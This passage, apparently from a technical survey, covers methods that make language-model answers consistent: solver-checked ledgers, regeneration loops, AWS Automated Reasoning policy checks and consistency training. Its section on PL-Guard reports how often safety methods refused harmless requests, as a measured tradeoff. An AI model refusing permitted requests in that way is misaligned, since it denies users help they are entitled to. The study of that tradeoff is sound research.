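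Salla and colleagues' loop can cause something similar by design. It can weaken a stored commitment without changing the answer, or withdraw an earlier answer that the user has already acted on. The record then passes the solver's check, but the answers the user has seen may still conflict.

#### How DRIFT-BENCH works

Kawada's benchmark, DRIFT-BENCH, has 816 test problems on logic grids, schedules and seating plans. In each problem, the user adds one to three constraints per turn for four to ten turns, and the model returns a complete solution after each turn. Another prompt extracts the new constraints and adds them to a record that Kawada calls a ledger. The solver Z3 checks whether the ledger is satisfiable and whether the solution fits it. Any solution that satisfies all the user's constraints so far counts as correct.

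The table gives the percentage of correct turns for four open-weight models. With repair, the model gets up to two more attempts whenever a check fails.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Ledger in the prompt | Ledger and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 27.9 | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 38.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 68.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 62.7 |

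Repair beat the best other method by 1.8 to 15.0 points. Kawada calls it MUS-Repair, after the minimal conflict sets it sends to the model, but those sets can't explain most of the gain. The system sends one only when it finds that the ledger is unsatisfiable, which happened twice for gpt-oss-20b, the model that gained most. It found a solution that conflicted with a satisfiable ledger 5,300 times. Nearly all the improvement must therefore come from checking the solution and asking the model again when the solution conflicted with the ledger, was incomplete or couldn't be read.

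Putting the ledger in the prompt without repair lowered accuracy by 3.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.1 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with direct answers. For Qwen3-32B, it raised accuracy on schedules from 41.1% to 56.9% but lowered it on logic grids from 35.6% to 24.0%. Kawada suggests that the ledger takes up space in the prompt that a small model needs for reasoning, but the average problem ends with about twelve constraints, so the ledger should be fairly short. Another possible cause is wrong entries in the ledger, which can lead to mistakes in later answers.

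#### Drift, forgetting and hard puzzles

After repair, drift accounted for 98.1% to 100% of the remaining errors. With Qwen3-8B, all 3,970 wrong solutions were cases of drift. Kawada concludes that models rarely contradict themselves after structured feedback but still forget their commitments.

The benchmark's design makes this result likely. Its generator accepts a new constraint only if it is compatible with all the earlier ones, so a correctly extracted ledger never contains a contradiction. Almost every wrong solution therefore counts as drift. Contradictions would probably make up a larger share of the errors in conversations where users change their minds or source documents disagree.

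Drift can also happen when a model fails to satisfy a constraint it has just received, not only when it forgets an earlier one. In the second turn of one seating problem, Qwen3-8B put Charlie next to Frank immediately after the user ruled this out. In the fourth turn, it moved Karen to place number 4, though the user had fixed her place as number 3 in the first turn, which looks like forgetting. Seating plans were the hardest area for every model. With repair, gpt-oss-20b got only 38.7% of them right, compared with 85.7% of schedules.

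The same question applies to the loss of accuracy over a conversation. With repair, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% correct at turn one to 40% at turn ten, and Qwen3-8B fell from 72% to 6%. Each turn adds about the same number of constraints, and a solution has to satisfy every constraint so far. If the model met each turn's constraints independently, with the same probability as in turn one, accuracy at turn ten would be 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, for gpt-oss-120b and 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%, for Qwen3-8B. These rough estimates are close to the actual results, so most of the decline may be due to harder puzzles. Giving the model all the constraints in a single message would help separate this explanation from forgetting, but Kawada reports no such test.

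All four models are open-weight releases from 2025, so stronger models may well have higher accuracy and lose less of it over ten turns.

### Checking the answer against the record

Whatever causes drift, a system can detect it with one more solver call that tests the record and the returned answer together. In Kawada's experiments, these checks flagged essentially every wrong solution that remained. The system returned those solutions anyway because it had used up its two retries.

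The system therefore has to do something when a check fails. It could return "unknown", as Salla and colleagues' loop does when its attempts run out, or warn the user which commitment the answer breaks. In problems like Kawada's, it could also return a solution from the solver. Z3 shows that a ledger is satisfiable by finding values that satisfy it, and these values form a complete rota or seating plan if the formulas also include the basic rules of the puzzle. A model has to write free-text answers, but the solver can first determine which statements must be true, as in the system by Oh and colleagues.

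The retries could also give the model more information. When a solution violated constraints in the ledger, Kawada's system told the model the type of error but not which constraints. Retrying after such an alarm produced a correct solution in 33.3% of cases for gpt-oss-20b, 21.2% for gpt-oss-120b and about 5% for the two Qwen models. Kawada proposes listing every violated constraint. This is untested on DRIFT-BENCH, but naming the violated requirements helped considerably in Hall and Eiers' experiment on the dialysis machine.

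Neither check can catch an extraction error that reverses a commitment in the ledger. A wrong entry can also make the ledger permanently unsatisfiable, because Kawada's algorithm never removes entries from earlier turns. With Qwen3-32B, repair made the ledger satisfiable again in only 17.2% of the cases where it had been flagged as unsatisfiable. A system needs a way to withdraw earlier commitments, and it should tell the user which ones have changed.

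### Loops that do not settle

A rewrite can resolve one conflict and cause another. If the model moves a meeting to avoid overfilling a room, the new time may clash with someone's other appointment. Rewriting can also introduce new claims. In Mündler and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's revised texts had slightly more sentences free of detected contradictions than the originals, partly because some rewrites added information. Rewriting can also lose correct claims, as it did with *FactCorrector*. There is little direct evidence on how often rewriting creates new contradictions, so a system should recheck the whole set of answers after each rewrite, including the parts the model wasn't asked to change.

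Some regeneration loops get stuck even when the feedback is perfect. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that a program can check exactly. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. One group of tasks required an exact word count while keeping certain phrases, so cutting words could remove a required phrase. Another required particular words, often in set positions. A third combined a set number of sentences with banned words or length limits. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which at least one draft met every requirement.

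| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.5 | 58.8 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

The two strongest models almost always succeeded, so exact feedback is enough for them on tasks like these. Other models differed widely, and better first drafts don't fully explain the differences. When revising the same Qwen3 14B drafts to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found a similar limit on reasoning tasks, where models stopped improving before reaching the accuracy that good feedback should have allowed.

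Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of failed regeneration runs included an exact copy of an earlier draft. Between 49% and 71% of failed runs ended with the same draft three times in a row, and some of the others cycled through two to four drafts.

Repetition is also a useful warning sign. Among exact-length runs that were still unsuccessful after four revisions, the odds of later success were about one twentieth as high when every revision was a repeat as when none was, after adjustment for how far the draft was from its target and other differences. A program can compare each draft with the earlier ones with very little computation, so it can end a loop as soon as drafts start repeating instead of using up the remaining attempts.

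Clearing the earlier conversation helps only modestly. Jiang and colleagues took runs that had started repeating and kept only the task, the current draft and its list of violations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that produced something new on the next attempt rose by 42 percentage points, but the share that eventually succeeded rose by only 11, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the gains were 49 and 5 points. With other models and tasks, clearing the conversation sometimes made repetition more likely.

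## Checking answers against an organisation's written rules

An organisation usually has written rules, such as an employer's leave policy or an airline's refund terms, and wants every answer to agree with them. If the rules and the facts of a case can all be true together, and each answer about the case follows from them, the answers can't contradict one another.

The main commercial system of this kind is Automated Reasoning checks, released in August 2025 by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, contains the experiments discussed here.

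### From a document to formal rules

The service turns a document into rules in four steps:

1. A program splits the document into passages. A language model translates each rule it finds into variables and formulas, and tries again if a formula is malformed.
2. The program merges variables with similar descriptions, so that rules from different passages refer to the same things.
3. Automatic checks look for unused variables and contradictory rules.
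4. A person reviews the rules, either as formulas or as "if … then" sentences, and tests them with sample questions and answers. A solver can also generate situations that the rules allow, and the reviewer decides whether they should be possible.

Most earlier systems translate the background rules again for every question, so there is no fixed version to review. Here the organisation reviews the rules once and reuses them, but the review can be a large job: one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service also produces a fidelity report, which scores how well the rules cover the document and links each rule to the statements that support it.

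### A leave-policy answer, step by step

Suppose a policy gives parental leave to full-time employees with at least 12 months of service, and to nobody else. As a formula,

eligible ⇔ (full-time ∧ months of service ≥ 12).

In an example from AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, an employee who has worked full-time for two years asks about parental leave, and the chatbot answers that the employee is eligible. The service has three language models separately translate this exchange into premises (full-time, 24 months of service) and a claim (eligible), and a solver checks whether the translations agree. By default, all three must agree before the service gives a verdict.

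The solver then looks for a situation in which the rules and the premises hold but the claim is false. There is none, so the claim is valid. Other facts lead to other findings:

| Facts in the exchange | Chatbot's answer | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 24 months | Eligible | Valid | The answer follows from the rules |
| Full-time, 3 months | Eligible | Invalid | The rules imply the opposite |
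| 24 months, hours not stated | Eligible | Satisfiable | True for full-time staff, false for part-time staff |

AWS uses "satisfiable" only for claims that the rules neither prove nor refute.

Without the words "and to nobody else", the second answer would be satisfiable instead of invalid, because no rule would deny leave to the employee with three months of service. A translation can miss this condition when the document states only that full-time employees with a year of service get leave, and readers have to infer that others don't.

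The service can return seven findings. It doesn't block anything itself, so the organisation's own application has to act on them. AWS recommends these actions:

| Finding | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the claim | Serve the answer |
| Invalid | They imply that the claim is false | Rewrite, and block the answer if rewriting keeps failing |
| Satisfiable | They leave the claim open | Rewrite to add the missing condition, or ask the user |
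| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules conflict | Ask the user to clarify, then check the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | Ask the user |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the service's limits | Split it up, or return a fallback message |
| No translations | No variable in the policy fits the text | Serve the answer unchecked, or use another filter |

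The solver has to test for "impossible" before "valid", because contradictory premises would otherwise make both "eligible" and "not eligible" count as valid.

A solver is most useful when a correct answer depends on an unusual combination of rules. An and colleagues describe a park that charges seniors $35.75 in the low season, including tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot answers no. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both rated this answer valid, on the assumption that buying park credit wouldn't help. The solver found that buying $15 of credit for $9 lowers the total to $35.34, even though using credit reduces the senior discount.

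### Rewriting the answer or asking the user

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks rewriting chatbot reference implementation*, a post from February 2026, introduces an open-source chatbot that repairs its answers using these findings. It is a form of regeneration with the policy as the fixed set of constraints:

1. The application starts with the most serious finding. Ambiguous translations come first, then impossible, invalid and satisfiable claims.
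2. It sends the model the original answer, the premises and claims that the service extracted, and the rules that the answer breaks. The prompt also contains the policy.
3. The model rewrites the answer. If it needs a fact that only the user knows, the chatbot asks, and continues without a reply after a time limit.
4. The service checks the new answer. AWS recommends a limit of two to five rounds, after which the application returns the best answer with a warning, or a default message.

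For the employee who didn't mention working hours, the solver returns one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false. The chatbot can ask about the hours or change the answer to "Yes, if you work full-time". The service treats that condition as a premise, so the new answer is valid.

After people had reviewed the rules, An and colleagues tested automatic rewriting with policies from six businesses. The share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds, mostly because the model added missing conditions to satisfiable answers. The next table shows how often an answer became valid within five rounds.

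| First finding | Became valid |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| No translations | 40.0% |
| Translation ambiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

Rewriting works when the answer is at fault. For ambiguous and untranslated answers, An and colleagues found that changing the policy's variables worked better.

The service that guided these rewrites also judged them, as in several of the earlier repair experiments. An and colleagues ran a second test on a public set of questions, using unreviewed rules, and added other judges. The share of valid answers rose from 10.5% to 23.6% over ten rounds. By the paper's figures, a panel of language-model judges rejected about 43% of the answers that the service finally accepted. That panel also rejects most correct answers, so the disagreement doesn't show whether the service or the panel was right.

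Fourteen of the questions are a clearer test because the source document didn't answer them. The service accepted a rewritten answer to one of them. A loop guided by the panel accepted answers to nine, and loops guided by three other judges accepted answers to all 14.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" but doesn't describe a test. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the figure to unambiguous translations. The figure therefore excludes the exchanges that are hardest for the service to interpret.

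The closest published test is the one by An and colleagues on the public questions. They checked 563 answers three times each, for 1,689 decisions in total:

| | Accepted as valid | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

Their main measure is soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers accepted ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

The service accepted only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its accuracy in the usual sense (the share of all decisions that were right) was 42.4%. A reader could easily misread "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" as meaning that the service accepts 99% of correct answers.

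A system that accepted nothing would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises this score, and they also report the share of correct answers accepted. They chose soundness because a company running a chatbot wants to know how often a request will receive a wrong approval. A customer who sees an approved answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong, which here was 10 in 179, or 5.6%.

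The next table compares the service with a language model that reads the document and judges the answer directly. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Soundness | Correct answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations must agree | 99.4 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| Service, single translation | 98.4 | 28.0 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1 | 55.0 | 7.3 |

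The judge accepted nearly four times as many correct answers as the service did with three translations, and only a slightly larger share of its approvals were wrong. The service's high soundness comes largely from approving few answers. Its advantage is that each approval comes with the rules that prove it, which an auditor can check.

These results may understate what a well-maintained policy can do, because nobody had reviewed the rules. In a case study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review raised the share of correct answers accepted from 25.0% to 45.5%, and soundness from 96.8% to 100%. But only 18 of the 62 test answers were incorrect, so even though none of them was approved, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 15%. Only about a third of the tests were held out from the review, so the reviewers may have fitted the rules to some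 of the other tests.

The incorrect answers in the larger test were also artificial. An and colleagues made most of them by removing or reversing a condition in a correct answer, or by merging contradictory conditions. They note that real chatbot errors may look different.

### Errors in the formal rules

If the service mistranslates a rule, it may give a wrong verdict on any answer that depends on that rule, whereas misreading an answer affects only the verdict on that answer.

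Ryanair's policy first states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The service translated both statements as absolute rules. Under these rules, a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated was both entitled and not entitled to a refund, so the service labelled a correct answer "impossible". Rewriting the answer couldn't fix this, because the rules contradicted each other.

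Unlike a contradiction, which produces a warning, a missing rule may lead the service to approve a wrong answer. In an AWS example, a chatbot tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that they qualify for parental leave. The formal version of the policy grants leave after six months but lacks the rule that excludes part-time staff, so the service finds the answer valid. A reviewer notices the error only because a test expects "invalid".

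#### The refinement tools of June 2026

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces two tools for such faults. The first repairs rules, using the current policy, the source document, the tests and, optionally, a plain-language instruction. It proposes a change, runs the tests, and adjusts the change if they still fail. The reviewer then sees the proposed rules and their effect on every test, and must approve them before anything changes.

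In the parental-leave example, AWS suggests instructing the tool to add a rule that makes part-time employees ineligible. The tool also has to restrict the old rule to full-time staff, because otherwise that rule would still grant leave after six months. The part-time employee would then be both eligible and ineligible, and the finding would change from "valid" to "impossible".

If a reviewer enters the wrong expected result for a test, the tool may change a correct rule into a wrong one to make the test pass. The tests also can't reveal faults in rules they don't cover. AWS advises comparing the fidelity reports from before and after a change, since a lower accuracy score may mean that the rules match the document less closely.

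The second tool deals with ambiguous variables. A policy may have one variable for "tenure in months" and another for "months of service", so the three models choose different ones. One model may also record 5% as 5 and another as 0.05. The tool proposes clearer descriptions or merges the duplicates.

Checking answers against written rules can't establish what an unclear document means. Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund if a flight is at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. All three models could choose the same reading and report full confidence even if the airline intended the other one.

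#### Statements outside the policy

The service checks only what the policy has variables for. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid.

An answer can also contain one claim that the service proves and another that it can't translate. AWS's sample code for combining findings ranks "no translations" as less serious than "valid", so it would label the whole answer valid. An application should check the list of untranslated claims before reporting to a user that an answer has passed. It also needs to confirm that the check ran, because with some ways of calling the service, a request without the right tags skips the check and returns no error.

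### Other designs from 2026

#### Computing the decision from the rules

Policy-as-logic, the method by Nair and colleagues that solved all of RuleArena's baggage problems, uses the solver to produce the decision instead of checking a finished answer. Claude Opus 4.7 translates the policy once into an answer set program, a type of logic program. A second model extracts the facts from each question without seeing the policy, and the solver works out the result. Answer set programs can express a general rule with exceptions, so they would suit Ryanair's policy, where "no refund" should apply unless an exception does.

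Separating the two jobs made the results less sensitive to wording. When Nair and colleagues rephrased the baggage questions, for example by adding distracting details or a frustrated tone, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was 98% with the solver and 27% with the policy in the prompt. The solver version also used about a tenth as many tokens per question, because the model didn't have to read the policy.

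The tax results show how a faulty translation of the rules can limit accuracy. Four models, ranging from 8 billion to about 120 billion parameters, all scored 31% with the solver. Since the scores were the same despite the range of sizes, the shared rules were probably the limit, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translated policies. The same models did even worse with the policy in the prompt, scoring 10% or less. But the newer models that Xiao and Cai tested all solved at least 65% of RuleArena's tax problems from the rules in the prompt, so for a strong model, an incomplete formal policy can be worse than the original text.

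The solver also made no clear difference on workplace conduct rules, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs. Accuracy was between 93% and 97% with either method. Once a model has decided whether an employee was under the influence, it has little left to deduce.

A formal policy can also be used only as guidance. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) put rules from Amazon's service into a financial assistant's prompt but didn't check the assistant's output against them. This raised its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%.

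#### Reasoning with uncertain facts

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses rules whose conditions require judgement, such as whether a request is harmful. A language model assigns each condition a probability, and a program called ProbLog combines them. Suppose a response is unsafe if the request is harmful and the response gives harmful instructions. If these conditions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and are independent, the response has a 0.72 probability of being unsafe. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the system prompts the model to refuse or rewrite.

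PL-Guard acts on the single most probable violation instead of combining the probabilities for all the rules. If it combined them, ten independent rules that each had a 10% chance of being violated would give a 65% chance of at least one violation, even though no single violation is likely. A similar error occurred in BeliefBank, where several weak rules together led to the conclusion that a rat was a cat.

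Chatterji and colleagues tested four methods on 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful. All four used the same 2024 model, Phi-3, and another language model scored the responses.

| Method | Harmful requests it helped with | Harmless requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
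| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard helped with 11 fewer harmful requests than the judge but refused 23 more harmless ones. The experiment tested PL-Guard at only one threshold, so it doesn't show whether the logic or a stricter setting caused the difference. A stricter judge might have produced similar figures. PL-Guard does make the tradeoff easier to adjust, since an operator can see which rule led to a refusal and change the threshold.

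#### Separating exact checks from judgements of meaning

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that take actions as well as answer questions. It checks every proposed tool call against a formal policy and blocks the calls that the policy forbids, so its guarantee depends on how good the policy is.

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, use exact checks only where a definite answer is possible. Their system helps assessors write reports on damaged medical devices. Before the model writes a section on the damage, a program checks that it has enough information:

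(device type ∧ serial number ∧ category) ∨ (category ∧ damage description ∧ responsible party).

If the serial number is missing, the second group of facts can still be enough. If both groups are incomplete, the program blocks the model from writing the section.

After the model has written an answer, a program compares its dates, identifiers and numbers with the source. The program accepts a date in a different format but flags an identifier with one wrong character. For ordinary sentences, the system measures how similar they are in meaning to the source and sends doubtful ones to the assessor.

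The system detected over 83% of invented structured details and 72% of invented statements. The first figure may not be close to 100% because, although comparing two identifiers is exact, the program first has to find them in the text and match each with the right entry in the source. Similarity is a weaker test than consistency, because sentences such as "the pump leaked" and "the pump did not leak" share a subject and most of their words but contradict each other. For claims like these, the assessor still has to compare the report with the evidence.

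## What each repair guarantees and what it costs

BeliefBank, Salla and colleagues' repair loop and AWS's service all use a solver, but they give users different guarantees. The guarantee depends on which constraints the solver receives, whether it may break them, and what the system returns when no repair works.

### The exact guarantees

If every constraint is hard, selection returns answers that satisfy all the constraints given to the solver, provided that some combination of the candidates does and the solver finishes. With yes-or-no questions, such a combination exists whenever the constraints are satisfiable, because yes and no are both candidates for every question. With open questions, it may not exist. For example, if Tbilisi is the model's only candidate for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia, and a hard constraint rules out a shared capital, the solver can only report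 that no combination works.

With soft constraints, selection guarantees only the lowest total penalty, and the chosen answers may still contradict each other. ConCoRD has this limitation because its only hard constraint is that each question gets exactly one answer. Mitchell and colleagues also describe its solutions as approximate, so it may not find the lowest penalty.

Large weights can make soft rules behave like hard ones. Suppose there are ten answers, each with confidence of at most 1. Flipping all of them adds a penalty of at most 10, so if every rule has a weight above 10, the solver never breaks a rule when some combination of answers satisfies them all. However, a false rule then forces a wrong answer, just as a false hard constraint would.

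Any guarantee of this kind covers only a single run of the solver, as Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) point out in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*. One run may keep "a sparrow is a bird" as true, and a later run on another batch of questions may change it to false. BeliefBank avoids this by solving for all its stored answers again after each batch, but this may change an answer that a user has already received.

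QXR, which deletes claims until a language model finds no more conflicts, guarantees consistency only if that model's verdicts are right. The proof by He and colleagues also covers each scope only separately. If a system checks the claims about each company separately, a claim about one company can still contradict a claim about another.

Rules in the prompt guarantee nothing, because the model may not follow them and no later step checks the answer. Even if a model follows the rules on 98% of test questions, that rate may not hold for other questions.

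Regeneration guarantees consistency only if a sound check controls what the user receives and the system has a fallback that always passes the check. In Salla and colleagues' loop, the fallback is "unknown", which adds nothing to the record. The record starts with the case file, which is satisfiable, and the system accepts a change only if the solver has found it satisfiable. The record is therefore still satisfiable after the last question, however badly the model answers.

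The argument fails if the system can stop in any other way. Salla and colleagues' system can, because it abandons a repair that would withdraw more than three earlier answers and marks the bundle as partly successful. VERGE, the loop for longer answers, returns its highest-scoring answer after three failed rounds, so it has no guarantee either.

### How translation errors weaken the guarantees

A solver's guarantee applies to formulas, but users read sentences. If each commitment matches the model's answer with probability p, and errors are independent, then

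P(all n commitments are correct) = pⁿ.

Salla and colleagues report an extraction accuracy of 0.9275. If errors are independent, the probability of extracting all five answers in a bundle correctly is 0.9275⁵, or about 0.69. It falls to 0.47 for ten answers and 0.22 for twenty. To have a 95% chance of getting all five right, the extractor would need to be 99% accurate on each.

The 0.69 is a lower limit on how often the final answers are consistent, because a gated system's answers must be consistent if all five commitments and the formal case file are correct. In the other 31% of bundles, the error may do no harm, for instance if the misread answer has no bearing on the others. But the calculation leaves out errors in the case file. Salla and colleagues' benchmark supplies a formal version of each case file, whereas a system that translates its own documents may misread a premise, and that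 error can affect every bundle that depends on the premise.

#### Correlated errors

The estimated share of error-free bundles depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If errors always occur together, as could happen if the extractor misunderstands a name that appears in every question, 92.75% of bundles are free of errors and the rest have all five commitments wrong. If no bundle has more than one error, 5 × 7.25% = 36.25% of bundles contain one, and about 64% are free of errors. For any extractor with this accuracy, the true share lies between about 64% and 93%.

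Correlated errors also limit the benefit of translating a statement several times, as VERGE and AWS's service do. If three translations were each independently wrong 7.25% of the time, at least two would be wrong only 1.5% of the time. But an ambiguous sentence can produce the same error in all three, so that they agree on the wrong formula.

#### Errors that trigger a fallback

If the system detects a failed extraction and returns "unknown", the user loses an answer but doesn't get a false verdict. A system that detected every failure would make no wrong commitments, but about 31% of its five-answer bundles would be missing at least one answer.

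Salla and colleagues state that every failed extraction triggered the fallback, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning gives no sign of an error. If only half of the failures trigger the fallback, about 3.6% of commitments contain an undetected error, and about 83% of bundles (0.964⁵) contain none.

#### Translation in selection

ConCoRD has a translation step, although it doesn't use formulas for the content of answers. A small model turns each question and answer into a statement for the NLI model. Its statements matched the reference wording in only 63% of validation examples. Some mismatches are nearly harmless, such as "a competing paradigm" for "competing paradigms". In one question about an image, though, a faulty conversion left the NLI model without the relations needed to correct "background" to "buildings".

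### Counting the calls

#### Selection and deletion

For n questions with J candidate answers each, ConCoRD's NLI model makes

n(n − 1)J²

comparisons. Ten questions with two candidates each give 20 statements. The model compares each with the 18 candidates for the other nine questions, which makes 20 × 18 = 360 comparisons. The order within a pair counts, because "a sparrow is a bird" may entail "a sparrow can breathe" without the reverse being true. With four candidates per question the number rises to 1,440, and with thirty questions and two candidates it is 3,480.

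The solver adds very little time. Mitchell and colleagues report that it took an average of under 4 milliseconds per question on BeliefBank, under 1 on questions about images and under 20 on Natural Questions. The Natural Questions figure was less than a tenth of the time that the question-answering and NLI models needed. Across BeliefBank and the image questions, they found only one batch that the solver couldn't handle efficiently, with time limits set at 30 seconds for BeliefBank and 10 for the image questions.

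Calanzone and colleagues timed ConCoRD on BeliefBank's 12,636 test questions. It took 3,669 seconds, compared with 2,405 for a retrained version of the same base model that used no NLI model or solver. ConCoRD's extra steps therefore added about a tenth of a second per question, probably mostly for the NLI comparisons.

QXR doesn't need to compare every pair of claims, but each of its queries is a call to a full language model. For 30 claims with four conflicting pairs, it would make roughly 39 sequential calls, which would take about 78 seconds at two seconds each. He and colleagues note that most of the search queries contain fewer claims than the whole set, so they take less compute than the first query in each round. Repeating each query to guard against wrong verdicts would multiply the number of calls.

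#### Rules in the prompt

Retrieval needs one search and one model call per question, and its main drawback is that it lengthens the prompt. If a rule takes 25 tokens, including 1,000 rules adds 25,000 tokens to each prompt, or 250,000 over ten questions. Including only the four best matches adds 100 tokens per question but is more likely to miss a relevant rule. A provider can process a fixed list of rules once and reuse the result, but this doesn't work for the part of the prompt that changes with each question. If the prompt includes earlier answers, the model has to answer the questions one at a time.

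#### Expected retries

The cost of regeneration depends on how often answers conflict. If a share c of answers cause a conflict, each repair attempt succeeds with probability s, and the system allows R attempts, then

expected attempts per question = c × [1 − (1 − s)ᴿ] ÷ s.

With two attempts, this simplifies to c(2 − s). Salla and colleagues report about 0.3 repair calls per question, and contradictions at an average of 18% of steps across their four domains. These figures are consistent if an attempt succeeds about a third of the time.

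A bundle of five questions then needs five calls for the answers, five for extraction and about 1.5 for repair, or about 11.5 in total instead of five. In the worst case, every answer uses both repair attempts and the total is 20. The solver runs at most 15 times, because it checks each answer and each repair once.

#### Why voting appears cheap

Voting over 20 samples takes 100 model calls for the same bundle. Yet Salla and colleagues found that with DeepSeek-R1, voting took only 2.75 times as long as answering directly, compared with 1.55 times for checking and repair. They don't explain why the ratio is so low, but the likely reason is that the samples ran in parallel.

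To produce each token, a processor has to load the model's parameters from memory, and for a single answer this takes up much of the time. When it generates 20 samples together, each load serves all of them, and it needs to read their shared prompt only once. By these figures, each extra sample added about 9% of the time for one direct answer. Each sample includes step-by-step reasoning, which takes 1.16 times as long as a direct answer, so running all 20 one after another would have taken about 23 times as long as answering directly.

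Generating the 20 answers in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of text. A provider that charges by the token will bill for all 20, and on a busy server they take up capacity that other requests could use. The repair loop can't shorten the wait for a single user in the same way, because each check depends on the answers before it.

### Training consistency into the model

A developer can instead train the model to give consistent answers, so that most of the work happens before the model is used. This requires access to the model's parameters, or at least to a service that can adjust them.

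#### LoCo-LMs

Calanzone and colleagues call their models LoCo-LMs, for logically consistent language models. Training reduces a quantity called the semantic loss, which for each constraint is

loss = −ln P(the model's answers satisfy the constraint).

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "a sparrow is a bird" and 0.4 to "a sparrow has feet". The answers break the rule only if the first is "yes" and the second is "no", so they satisfy it with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the loss is 0.78. Raising the second probability to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.09. Lowering the first to 0.1 instead would reduce it further, to 0.06, but the model would then wrongly reject "a sparrow is a bird".

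To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues add known facts to the constraints. If the training data includes the fact that a sparrow is a bird, training counts only the case in which both statements are true. The probability of that case is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and training increases it by raising both numbers.

They trained the smaller Macaw model on facts about seven entities and tested it on BeliefBank's other 85. Consistency rose from 0.83 to 0.99, compared with 0.91 for ConCoRD. Ordinary training on the same facts lowered consistency to 0.72, because the model learned to call nearly everything false. But when training included three quarters of the available facts, both methods reached 0.98.

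Training on one type of rule can make a model worse at another. The next table shows how often the answers of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, were consistent with each other after different kinds of training. "Negation" means giving opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and "contrapositive" means following the rule "if A, then B" in the form "if not B, then not A".

| Training | Implication | Negation | Contrapositive |
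|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Negation rules | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Implication rules | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implications almost always gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. Training on both implications and negations avoided this but made the model somewhat less consistent on implications. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 52.3 to 62.2 (lower is better).

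The models transferred better to new facts. Models trained on implications from BeliefBank also did better than the original model on EntailmentBank, whose rules chain several implications together, without further training. Calanzone and colleagues suspect that similarity between the training and test facts explains some of their results. The gains are therefore likely to carry over to similar subjects and the same types of rule, but other uses need testing.

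#### Reinforcement learning with a solver

Two projects from 2026 use a solver to score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They differ in whether the model still uses the solver after training.

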